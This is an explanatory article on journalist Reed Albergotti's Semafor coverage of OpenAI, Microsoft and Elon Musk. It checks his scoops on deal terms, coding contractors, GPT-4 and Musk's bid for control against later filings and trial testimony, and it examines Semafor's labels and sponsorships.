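# Reed Albergotti's reporting on AI labs for Semafor

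## Who Reed Albergotti is and how his Semafor articles are built

Reed Albergotti is an American journalist who covers technology companies, especially AI companies, for the news site Semafor. Justin Smith, a former chief executive of Bloomberg Media, and Ben Smith, a former media columnist for the New York Times, founded Semafor in 2022. Albergotti joined that year as its first technology editor. In October 2026 he also became its first San Francisco bureau chief and the host of "Future Proof", a weekly show about AI. His work for Semafor includes scoops, interviews with the heads of AI companies, and opinion, which Semafor labels separately.

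### From cycling to AI labs

Albergotti spent twelve years at the Wall Street Journal, where his beats ranged from sports to white-collar crime. His best-known story there, which involved both, was about doping on Lance Armstrong's cycling team. He uncovered emails detailing the doping in 2010, as Roush recounts in *Semafor names Albergotti its San Fran bureau chief* (2026). He and Vanessa O'Connell turned the coverage that followed into a bestselling book, "Wheelmen".

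He then moved to The Information, a technology news site, where he wrote about secretive companies such as the startup Magic Leap and reported on sexual harassment in venture capital. *Reed Albergotti*, his speaker biography for the Austin festival SXSW, credits that reporting with leading to a California law that protects entrepreneurs from harassment by investors. Participants supply these biographies themselves, so the claim is best read as his own. He next joined the Washington Post, where he covered consumer electronics, particularly Apple. In 2021 he also profiled Philip Agre, a computer scientist who had trained in AI and later became a critic of the field. His honours include a George Polk Award, according to the conference organiser RAISE Summit.

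Like cycling teams, venture firms and Apple, AI labs guard their business closely. Reporters learn about such places largely from documents not meant to circulate and from insiders who do not want to be named, and Albergotti's scoops about AI labs rest on similar material.

Albergotti writes a twice-weekly technology newsletter that, by Semafor's own count, reaches more than 30,000 senior technology executives, so his readers and the people he writes about overlap a good deal. By June 2026 the articles on his author page, Semafor's *Reed Albergotti*, ranged from interviews with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft to a report on a stalled White House order on AI.

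### OpenAI, Anthropic and effective altruism

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a capped-profit company, whose investors could earn a return up to a limit, with anything above that going to the charity. The charity's directors, here called OpenAI's nonprofit board, controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. According to *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* in the newsletter Obsolete, they owed their duty to "humanity" and not to investors or employees. How investors get paid and who sits on the board are of little interest at most startups, but they were news at OpenAI in 2023, and much of Albergotti's early AI reporting dealt with one or the other.

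Anthropic, a close rival of OpenAI, makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. From the beginning it has presented itself as devoted to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. That harm could come from criminals misusing the systems or from people losing control of very capable ones. People disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and what governments should do about them.

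Some of the money and many of the people in AI safety come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. According to Obsolete, the largest funder of AI safety work at the end of 2023 was Open Philanthropy, a foundation aligned with EA. But people can worry about AI without belonging to EA, and Alan Turing wrote about the danger of machines outstripping people decades before the movement existed. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of EA's most prominent figures and an early investor in Semafor.

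### What goes under which label

Semafor divides its longer articles into labelled parts, a format it calls a "Semaform". Its executive editor, Gina Chua, argued at the launch in *What is a Semaform, anyway?* (2022) that conventional news stories weave fact and analysis together so tightly that readers have trouble telling them apart. Ben Smith was blunter in The Verge's August 2026 podcast interview, *It's about ethics in journalism, with Ben Smith*. He said newspaper reporters smuggle in their own opinions by finding an expert to voice them. He added that experienced beat reporters are experts too and that readers want to know what they think, and he named Albergotti as one of two examples at Semafor.

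An article of 9 January 2023, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT*, shows how the sorting works in practice.

| Label | What belongs there | In the Microsoft article |
|---|---|---|
| The News, or The Scoop | The facts, with the second label when Semafor has them first | Microsoft has been in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI |
| Know More | Further facts and background | Absent |
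| Reed's view | The author's own analysis | The investment is not much of a gamble for Microsoft |
| Room for Disagreement | A view opposed to the author's | Rivals such as Stability AI may compete fiercely with OpenAI |
| The View From | A perspective from another place or party | A story by ChatGPT in the voice of a Wall Street analyst |
| Notable | Good work on the subject from elsewhere | Absent |

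Chua's original list did not include "Know More", but Semafor's writers were using it within weeks of the launch. "Notable" usually holds links or findings from elsewhere. Chua's "Notable" section included a Pew survey in which 76% of Americans, but a much smaller share of journalists, thought journalists should strive to give every side of an issue.

The most obvious benefit to readers is that each opinion has a named author and a date. Albergotti's judgement that Microsoft was risking little appears under his first name, and anyone can go back and check whether he was right. Ben Smith told The Verge that analysis is interesting only if there is some chance of its being wrong. That is a fair standard, and the article format makes it easy to hold Smith's reporters to it.

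The articles don't always keep to their section labels. Under "The Scoop", the Microsoft article calls ChatGPT "wildly popular" and says that a cap on profits is unusual in venture deals. Both may well be true, but they are the sort of characterisation and context that Chua wanted to separate out. "Reed's view", meanwhile, includes plain information. It reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said each exchange with the chatbot cost a few cents in computing power, and that The Information had reported talks about putting OpenAI's technology into Word and Outlook.

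Headlines don't fall under any label. Soon after Semafor launched, the weblog Pixel Envy discussed this general problem in *Checking in on Semafor's Separation of Factual Information and Analysis*, using an article about a hoax tweet and the drugmaker Eli Lilly. Semafor wrote in the headline that the tweet drove down the company's share price, but in the first sentence it wrote only that the price fell after the tweet, a weaker claim that is easier to prove.

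### What unnamed sources leave open

Labels are least helpful in Albergotti's most valuable reporting. Semafor attributed the terms of the Microsoft deal to "people familiar with the matter", the usual phrase for sources the reporter knows but does not name. Readers cannot tell from the article how many people these were, whom they worked for, or what they stood to gain from publication. Semafor also cited documents sent to prospective investors, without making clear whether its reporters had read them or only heard about them. Since the documents had already left the two companies, the sources could have come from any number of investment firms.

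Readers can still check some of the article. It credits the Wall Street Journal and The Information for their earlier reporting, and notes that Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment. It also says that it was unclear whether the parties had finalised the deal, and that the terms could change or the deal could fall apart. These caveats matter when judging the article later, because a report that talks are under way can be accurate even if the talks fail.

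Chua described the factual part of a Semaform as the "undisputed facts". This is an odd description of a scoop, because only one outlet has the story at publication and nobody has had the chance to dispute it. For example, within weeks of its launch, Semafor reported that Elon Musk had invited Bankman-Fried to roll a $100 million stake in Twitter into the company after Musk took it private. Musk denied it and accused Semafor of a conflict of interest, as Blockworks recounts in *News Startup Semafor To Return Funds Linked to FTX Founder*. A later record, such as a contract, a company's announcement or testimony in court, can settle such a dispute.

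"Room for Disagreement" doesn't check the scoop's sourcing either. Ben Smith says that Semafor goes out of its way to find somebody who disagrees with its reporters, but the Microsoft article names no such person and raises the objection in its own voice. That objection concerns OpenAI's prospects, so it responds only to Albergotti's opinion. "The View From ChatGPT" is even less of a check, since OpenAI's own product wrote it and predicted "incredible results" from the partnership.

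### Investors, sponsors and advisers

Before Semafor launched, Bankman-Fried invested about $10 million of the roughly $25 million its founders raised. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a month after Semafor published its first articles, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud. In a memo to staff that December, Justin Smith wrote that the investment had not yet converted into shares and that Bankman-Fried had no influence over coverage, according to Blockworks. In January 2023, Smith announced a plan to buy out the interest and hold the money in a separate account until the authorities gave guidance, Reuters reported in *Media startup Semafor plans buyout of Sam Bankman-Fried's investment*.

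Semafor raised the replacement money in May. Nishant (2023), in *Media start-up Semafor raises $19 million to buy out Sam Bankman-Fried's investment*, lists the Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang and the KKR co-founder Henry Kravis among the new backers. Semafor said the $10 million would go to FTX's creditors as officials directed, according to Editor & Publisher's *Semafor banks $19 million in new funding*.

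So Bankman-Fried was no longer a Semafor investor by the time of most of the events that Albergotti is known for covering. The connection is still relevant to Albergotti's beat because of Bankman-Fried's place in effective altruism, and Obsolete faulted a Semafor article on the movement's role at OpenAI for discussing him without disclosing his former stake. But Semafor was also the first to report that early employees of his trading firm had tried to force him out in 2018 over dishonesty and reckless risk-taking, which it probably would not have done if an investor controlled its coverage.

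Semafor's later investors have no seats on its board. The company raised another $30 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $330 million. Axios' *Semafor raises $30M at a $330M valuation* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at roughly $40 million, about half from events and half from advertising. Companies that Albergotti covers are now involved in both.

Microsoft was an early case. In February 2024 it began sponsoring Signals, a Semafor news feed whose staff used AI tools to gather perspectives from around the world. Maher (2024), in *Semafor executive editor Gina Chua explains its Microsoft-sponsored 'Signals' format*, calls the sponsorship "substantial" and says that Semafor's newsroom built the tool and Microsoft helped refine it.

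Albergotti's own podcast, "Future Proof", consists of conversations with executives, founders, policymakers and investors in AI and technology, and its exclusive sponsor is Google Workspace with Gemini, as Katz reported in *Semafor Names Reed Albergotti San Francisco Bureau Chief With New AI Podcast* (2026). Workspace is Google's office software, and Gemini is its AI model, which competes directly with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Albergotti will be questioning Google's rivals, and perhaps Google's executives, on a programme that Google pays for.

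Semafor's business show, "Compound Interest", gives some idea of how the company handles sponsored segments. Segments made with the show's sponsor, Amazon Business, replace ordinary advertising breaks. Rachel Keidan (2026) explains in *Semafor launches Compound Interest, a new video & audio show* that Semafor's chief revenue officer conducts those conversations. If "Future Proof" follows the same pattern, Albergotti will not have to conduct the sponsored conversations with Google, though they will run in the same episode as the editorial ones.

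Semafor writes in its published policy on independence that advertisers "have no bearing on our editorial coverage", and it promises to keep news strictly separate from third-party advertisements. Commercial material must be recognisable as such, and the nature of any advertising relationship must be clear to the audience. The policy covers only advertising. It has no rule for the people who advise Semafor on its conferences, who overlap most with Albergotti's beat.

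Semafor named Albergotti and the rest of its newsroom to lead Silicon Valley & The World, a two-day conference scheduled for November 2026. The co-chairs of its advisory board include Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Ruth Porat of Google. Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, are members. According to the announcement, the board helps shape the event's "strategic direction".

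Nilay Patel, who hosts The Verge's podcast, asked Ben Smith how a newsroom can do challenging journalism about its own advisers. Smith called the question reasonable. He said the journalism is "totally independent" of the advisers, and that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg have similar bodies for their own events. That shows the practice is common, but it doesn't fully answer Patel's question. Smith gave a better answer about executives who might cancel an appearance over a story they disliked. He said this was part of doing journalism, and reporters could not let themselves think about it.

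## Scoops on OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, its contractors and GPT-4

### The terms of the Microsoft deal

On 9 January 2023, Albergotti and Liz Hoffman, who covers finance for Semafor, reported that Microsoft was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. The deal would value OpenAI at $29 billion, including the new money, according to people familiar with the matter. Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion after Elon Musk stopped funding the charity. A year after the report, Microsoft began sponsoring a Semafor news feed.

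The deal would divide profits in an unusual way. Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recouped its investment. After that, Microsoft would get 49%, other investors would share 49% between them, and OpenAI's nonprofit would get 2%. The cap on returns would vary between groups of investors.

If only the new $10 billion counted, Microsoft would have its money back once OpenAI had made about $13.3 billion in profit, since Microsoft would receive 75% of it. Of the next $10 billion in profit, Microsoft would collect $4.9 billion and the nonprofit $200 million. Semafor said it did not know whether OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's cloud service would count towards the payback, which could change the calculation a great deal.

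Microsoft and OpenAI announced a deal two weeks later, on 23 January. They called it a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" but gave no figure, as Capelouto (2023) noted in *Microsoft announces new multi-billion dollar investment in ChatGPT creator OpenAI*. Four days later, Semafor wrote that Microsoft had confirmed funding "first reported by Semafor". This was slightly overstated, since Microsoft had not confirmed the $10 billion and The Information had reported talks about a bigger stake the previous October.

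Microsoft first disclosed its total commitment to OpenAI, $13 billion, in its filing for the quarter that ended in September 2024, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's financial disclosures show how OpenAI is fueling growth*. A merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), listed $10 billion of that under January 2023. Albergotti and Hoffman had reported the $10 billion figure more than two years before the regulator published it.

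More terms of the deal came out in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's board learned from a January 2023 memo that the company could expect up to $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). That figure would grow by 20% a year from 2025. At the percentages Semafor reported, and without the yearly increases, OpenAI would have had to earn roughly $180 billion before Microsoft received $92 billion.

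David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the investors' combined targets at $275 billion. The nonprofit's part of that was $6.08 billion, or about 2.2%, close to Semafor's 2%. But Semafor did not mention that the nonprofit was also due any profit above the caps, so readers could easily have thought 2% was all it would ever get.

The 49% is harder to match with later events. Semafor called it a "stake" that reflected ownership, but in an ordinary venture deal $10 billion buys about 34% of a company worth $29 billion. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and replaced the profit-sharing formula with shares, Microsoft ended up with roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). Without dilution from OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it would have had 32.5%. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler had argued a year earlier that a right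 to 49% of the profits was unlikely to become 49% of the shares. That seems right, since the profit right had a cap that shares do not have. Microsoft's $92 billion was about a third of the $275 billion, close to the 32.5%, though this may be a coincidence.

### How much of the money had arrived

Albergotti published a second scoop about the deal ten months after it was made. On 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Albergotti (2023) reported in a separate item in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* that Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the $10 billion. He wrote that Microsoft was paying in instalments and that a significant portion was cloud computing rather than cash. His sources were people familiar with the agreement, and both companies declined to comment. The unpaid balance gave Microsoft leverage during the crisis.

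Microsoft's accounts support the claim about instalments. By 30 September 2025 it had funded $11.6 billion of its $13 billion commitment, according to a filing quoted by the newsletter Deep Quarry. The Polish technology site CentrumXP put the figure at $11.9 billion in *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, its report on Microsoft's next annual accounts. Microsoft therefore still owed about $1.1 billion more than three years after the announcement. These totals don't show how much it had paid by November 2023, or how much of that was computing. The claim that it had paid "a fraction" is also too vague to be easily proved wrong.

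The item also clarified that much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was time on Microsoft's own machines. Readers of the first scoop, in January 2023, might have assumed it was all cash.

### Was it a gamble?

Albergotti had argued in "Reed's view" that the investment "isn't much of a gamble" partly for this reason. OpenAI was losing money on every ChatGPT conversation, but it would spend most of the investment on Microsoft's cloud. If OpenAI ever became profitable, Microsoft would collect 75% of the profits until it had its money back. He wrote that the bigger prize was the chance to develop the technology alongside OpenAI, which would put Microsoft ahead of Google.

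*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), later examined three such partnerships, including this one. It called the arrangement "circular spending" and described it as a way for a cloud company to reduce its potential losses. One unnamed cloud company had noted internally that if its AI partner failed, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. The FTC staff, who had read the companies' confidential documents, gave an account close to Albergotti's argument.

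Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed when testifying in 2026, calling the investment a "one-way door", GeekWire reported from the trial. Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so its own AI teams went without one. It was also handing much of its core research to a company it did not control. When Musk's lawyer brought up the $92 billion, Nadella replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative".

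Nadella had a motive to stress the danger, because Microsoft was a defendant and its lawyers wanted the jury to see the return as a reward for risk. But he identified a gap in Albergotti's argument. When OpenAI spends Microsoft's money on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft gets the money back but gives up computing capacity it could have used to serve other customers or train its own models. Albergotti was probably right that Microsoft had limited its cash losses, but he said much less about the downsides of depending on OpenAI.

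The investment has paid off so far. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to CentrumXP. Microsoft's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) lists net losses of $4.8 billion on its stake in OpenAI in fiscal 2025 and net gains of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026, mostly from the restructuring. These results don't prove that the investment was safe in January 2023, since risky investments sometimes pay off.

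Under "Room for Disagreement", Semafor objected that AI companies might have no "moats", meaning lasting advantages that keep competitors out. The rival it named, Stability AI, was a poor choice because OpenAI's closest competitor turned out to be Anthropic. The worry was reasonable, but it concerned OpenAI's profits more than Microsoft's cloud fees, which OpenAI has to pay whether or not it makes a profit.

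### A thousand contractors

Albergotti wrote his next OpenAI scoop, about how the company taught its models to program, with Louise Matsakis, then his co-writer on Semafor's technology newsletter. On 27 January 2023, Albergotti and Matsakis (2023) reported in *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 remote contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 60% of them labelled images, audio clips and other data. The other 40% were programmers who wrote examples of software tasks to train the models. These roughly 400 programmers outnumbered OpenAI's entire staff, which Altman had recently put at 375.

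The numbers came from people familiar with the matter, and OpenAI declined to comment on its hiring. The reporters based their description of the work on a Spanish-language job listing and an account from a software developer in South America who had taken OpenAI's five-hour, unpaid test. OpenAI gave him programming problems and asked him to explain in written English how he would approach each one before he solved it. If he found a bug, he had to describe what was wrong and how to correct it, as well as fixing it.

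The developer's account is good first-hand evidence about the test but not about the job, because OpenAI had neither hired nor rejected him. He thought OpenAI "most likely" wanted step-by-step reasoning as training data, and the reporters wrote only that it "appears to be" building such a collection.

His guess fits how developers train language models. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, in this case including code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, to make the correct continuation more likely. This teaches the model what code usually looks like, but finished code rarely includes the reasoning behind it, the approaches the programmer rejected or the mistakes made along the way.

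The contractors could supply what was missing as examples for fine-tuning, a second stage in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set. Each example might contain a problem, a plan in plain English and a working solution, or a faulty program, an explanation of the fault and a corrected version. The model learns to produce the same sequence of steps when given a new problem. Writing the plan first also helps the model because it can draw on the plan as it writes the code.

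Other developers also wanted programmers to teach their AI to code, a practice Albergotti and Matsakis had noticed early. Google managers asked Turing, a startup that rents out part-time software engineers, whether its programmers could teach Google's AI to code better, according to a person Efrati cites in *The Startup Fueling OpenAI and Anthropic's Coding Race*.

### Has basic coding become obsolete?

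The headline described OpenAI's goal, and in "Reed's view" Albergotti predicted that GitHub's Copilot, which used OpenAI's technology to complete lines of code, was about to become "more like an autopilot". He expected it to take over some of the rote work and ultimately eliminate some programming jobs. He compared the likely change to the effect of heavy equipment on construction.

By early 2026, much of this had happened at the companies closest to the technology. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* that software engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code. OpenAI engineers can ship code 10 or even 100 times faster than before AI, according to the newsletter Every. Product managers and salespeople there also use Codex, the company's coding agent, to write and submit code that runs on its internal systems.

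Some caution is warranted because OpenAI sells the tool, and shipping code faster doesn't necessarily make software better. The engineers who maintain OpenAI's internal systems told Every that they were struggling to keep up with a "deluge". Still, the forecast about rote work was right, at least for companies like these, where basic code is still necessary but people no longer have to type it. Albergotti's prediction about jobs is a separate matter, since an engineer who has stopped writing code may still be employed to decide what the software should do and to check the results.

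Semafor thought it highly likely that OpenAI would hit major roadblocks, citing self-driving cars, which had seemed imminent in 2013 and distant ten years later. That objection has held up poorly, because coding turned out to be a much easier case. One likely reason is that a computer can run and test a program immediately, cheaply and without putting anyone at risk, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems. Later coding models learned partly this way, so the contractors' examples don't account for all of their ability.

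### GPT-4 in Bing

On 1 February 2023 Albergotti reported, this time alone, that Microsoft would add GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, to its search engine Bing "in the coming weeks". *ChatGPT is about to get even better* (Albergotti, 2023) relied on people familiar with the product and the plans for its release. Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment. Albergotti credited The Information with the earlier news that Microsoft planned to use OpenAI's technology in Bing, and his own report added the model and the timing.

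He was right about both. Minutes after OpenAI announced GPT-4 in mid-March, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on a version customised for search. Anyone who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had already used an early version, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Bing's use of GPT-4 therefore began around 7 February, less than a week after his article. Of the three stories, this was the quickest to check and the most clearly confirmed.

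The article's other claims were partly right. OpenAI did release a ChatGPT mobile app that May. Albergotti also reported that the company planned to test video generation in its image tool, Dall-E, but it eventually introduced video in a separate product, Sora. His sources described speed as one of GPT-4's main improvements, and he called it the most interesting, but the version OpenAI offered ChatGPT subscribers in March was slower than ChatGPT's existing model. His sources may have seen a different version, such as the one Microsoft adapted for Bing.

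Three weeks after Semafor printed the doubts about competitive moats, Albergotti argued that anyone could build similar software, but few companies had the supercomputers to run it, and that OpenAI was now learning from its users. They could rate an answer with a thumbs up or down and type in the "ideal answer", which gave OpenAI free material similar to what it was paying contractors to write.

### One trillion parameters

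On 24 March 2023, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *The secret history of Musk, Altman, and OpenAI* that GPT-4 "has 1 trillion parameters". The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI had withheld the model's size from the technical report it published with GPT-4 ten days earlier, citing competition and safety.

Albergotti gave no source for the number, though he repeatedly attributed other claims in the article to people familiar with the matter. He had spoken to eight people for the article, but he described them as familiar with the inside story of Musk's break with OpenAI five years earlier, and they may have known nothing about the design of GPT-4. Readers could not tell whether the number came from one of them, from somebody else or from talk in the industry.

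Later estimates were higher. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, divided into groups so that the model uses only some of them for each word. If that is correct, Albergotti's figure was the right order of magnitude but well short of the total. OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure since, so neither number is officially confirmed.

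## Reporting on who controls OpenAI: Musk's bid, Altman's firing and the 2026 trial

### The takeover story

The unsourced figure for GPT-4's size appeared in passing in an article about Elon Musk's break with OpenAI. Musk had been complaining on Twitter that a charity he had funded was now a business. Albergotti told readers that the tweets got him thinking, and that the story was hard to get because many people in the industry feared Musk's anger.

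According to Albergotti's eight unnamed sources, Musk told Sam Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, and offered to take control and run it himself. Altman, Greg Brockman and the other founders refused, and Musk left. On 20 February OpenAI announced that he was leaving the board because his company Tesla would be competing with it for AI talent. Few employees believed this was the real reason. Musk had promised about $1 billion over several years, and OpenAI said he would keep giving money, but he stopped. Without his money, OpenAI could not pay to train large models on supercomputers, and in 2019 it created the capped-profit company.

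OpenAI declined to comment and Musk did not respond, so readers had to rely mostly on the unnamed sources. Documents began to appear a year later, when OpenAI responded to a lawsuit from Musk by publishing some of his old emails. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and wanted to win the case, but they date from the time of the dispute, and Musk wrote several of the most useful ones.

### Two bids for control

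The remark about Google is the easiest part to confirm. On 31 January 2018, Musk wrote to Altman, Brockman and a third co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI (2024) published the email in a collection titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

The bid for control was real too, but Albergotti's account seems to merge two episodes. The first was in autumn 2017. That summer the founders, including Musk, had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power. Musk wanted to be its chief executive, own 50% to 60% of it and appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

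Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup.

The second episode was a proposal to fold OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI's timeline dates it to January 2018, but in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) OpenAI wrote that Musk began pressing for a merger within weeks of the September quarrel. In his email of 31 January, Musk named two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, but did not mention a merger. Better evidence comes from early February, when he forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its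 cash cow" and called it "exactly right". OpenAI had quoted that message in an earlier post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024).

Albergotti's date therefore fits the Tesla proposal, while his description of Musk running OpenAI himself fits the 2017 plan better. Either would have put Musk in charge, so the main claim holds up. But the article left out that Musk had wanted a for-profit company and had even registered one, which was the most awkward fact for him. It also gave Musk's withdrawal too much weight. Albergotti wrote that Musk helped spur the creation of the for-profit company by going back on his pledge, but the founders had agreed on such a company before he stopped paying. Losing his money probably made the need for one more urgent.

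As Albergotti reported, the other founders refused Musk. Altman testified in 2026 that they felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). But they were less united than Albergotti's article suggests. In the same email of September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks, and that they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much. Sutskever was one of the directors who dismissed Altman six years later.

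### What Musk promised and what he paid

Albergotti described the $1 billion in one place as a pledge by a group of backers and in another as Musk's own promise. A 2015 email explains the confusion. In it, Musk suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." He had guaranteed the total, and his own share depended on what others gave.

Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, during the quarrel over control, not after he left in February 2018, as the article also claims. Altman testified that this left OpenAI running "on a shoestring", according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor, then covered salaries and running costs.

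OpenAI did, however, raise just under $50 million in 2018, about half its goal, and that December Altman told Musk it had enough money for roughly two years. But it lacked the far larger sum it expected to need for computing. Albergotti's statement that it could not pay for supercomputers is reasonable if it refers to those later costs.

His most serious error was stating that Musk "had already contributed $100 million". The claim appears in brackets, in a sentence attributed to people familiar with the matter. Further down, the article quotes a tweet in which Musk put his donations at about $100 million. Readers might have taken the tweet as confirmation, but the sources could have got the number from Musk.

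Other journalists soon doubted the figure. The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* relayed a finding that only $15 million could be traced to him, and TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* covered his later figure of $50 million. In March 2024 OpenAI put the amount at less than $45 million. Musk answered under oath after OpenAI's lawyer had asked several times and the judge had told him to reply. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The figure in Albergotti's article was more than two and a half times that amount.

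Checking public records would have raised doubts about the $100 million figure. Donors gave the nonprofit $133.2 million through 2021, according to tax filings cited by TechStory, so $100 million would have been three-quarters of that total. Albergotti had used tax documents to establish when Altman became OpenAI's president. The total could not have disproved Musk's claim, but it was a good reason to attribute the figure to Musk alone. The web version, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), still includes the $100 million figure, though it adds a credit to The Information for first reporting that Altman owned no shares in the for-profit company.

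### Musk's side

Musk told the jury that he had meant his majority to shrink quickly as other investors joined. He said the co-founders went back on terms they had accepted and really wanted a company in which they would own as much as possible. He said he objected to turning a charity into a business, not to for-profit AI companies in general. He runs one, xAI, and conceded that being for-profit creates some safety risk there too. He said that besides money he had given OpenAI his reputation and ideas, and that without him "it would not exist".

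Brockman's private journal partly supports Musk. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He expected Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company. OpenAI published longer extracts in reply. It said that Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit, that they never accepted it, and that nobody lied to him. That may be true, but the journal shows that Musk was right to suspect them of considering a for-profit company without him.

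Albergotti's article included none of this, and the journal was private at the time. His version is close to the one OpenAI later published, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that his sources leaned towards OpenAI's side.

In "Reed's view", Albergotti argued that the dispute had little to do with OpenAI's for-profit status and that Musk was driven more by ego, power and a genuine wish to see AI developed safely. The emails support him on power. But Musk's 2017 complaint about paying for somebody else's startup was partly about for-profit status, and he made it well before ChatGPT gave him a reason to feel left out.

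### The verdict and "everybody lost"

Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the charity's mission. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, The Ringer reported. OpenAI had argued that any harm came before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

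The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged Musk or the charity. OpenAI had sent Musk an advance copy of its announcement of the capped-profit company in March 2019, and this evidence may have hurt him on timing. By OpenAI's account, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the company. Musk said he would appeal.

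Albergotti had published a column in Semafor after closing arguments, a few days before the verdict. At the time, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Musk about a 20% chance of winning, down from 58% at the start of the trial. Albergotti argued that "everybody lost" whatever the jury decided, because the trial had revealed the worst side of powerful people in technology. He had little sympathy for the claim that the charity had been stolen. He wrote that it was far richer than when Musk left, and only because OpenAI had launched a for-profit company.

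He was right that the charity had become much richer. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the charity's stake in the company at about $130 billion. But a charity can gain money and still break its promises to donors. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, the trial lawyer Ray Seilie said the unanswered legal question was how much freedom a nonprofit has to restructure after making such commitments. Albergotti also wrote that Musk wanted both the company and the charity to "go down in flames", which is harsher than anything Musk asked the court to do.

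Axios agreed with Albergotti that the whole industry looked bad, but noted that Altman had come out stronger, since a loss could have cost him his job. Axios's summary of the result seems better. Some evidence supports Albergotti's further claim that the case was "really about" feeding public anger at AI. Two days before the trial, Musk approached Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman rebuffed him, Musk reportedly warned that Brockman and Altman would become "the most hated men in America". Still, the remedies Musk wanted would have changed who ran OpenAI, so publicity was probably not his only aim.

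### Hoffman and the shrinking board

Musk's lawyers also spent much of the trial on the board's firing of Altman on 17 November 2023. The board said in a statement, reproduced in the blog page *Archive for November 17, 2023* (2023), that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Two days after the firing, in the same newsletter as his report on Microsoft's instalments, Albergotti reported that Reid Hoffman had been privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board that spring.

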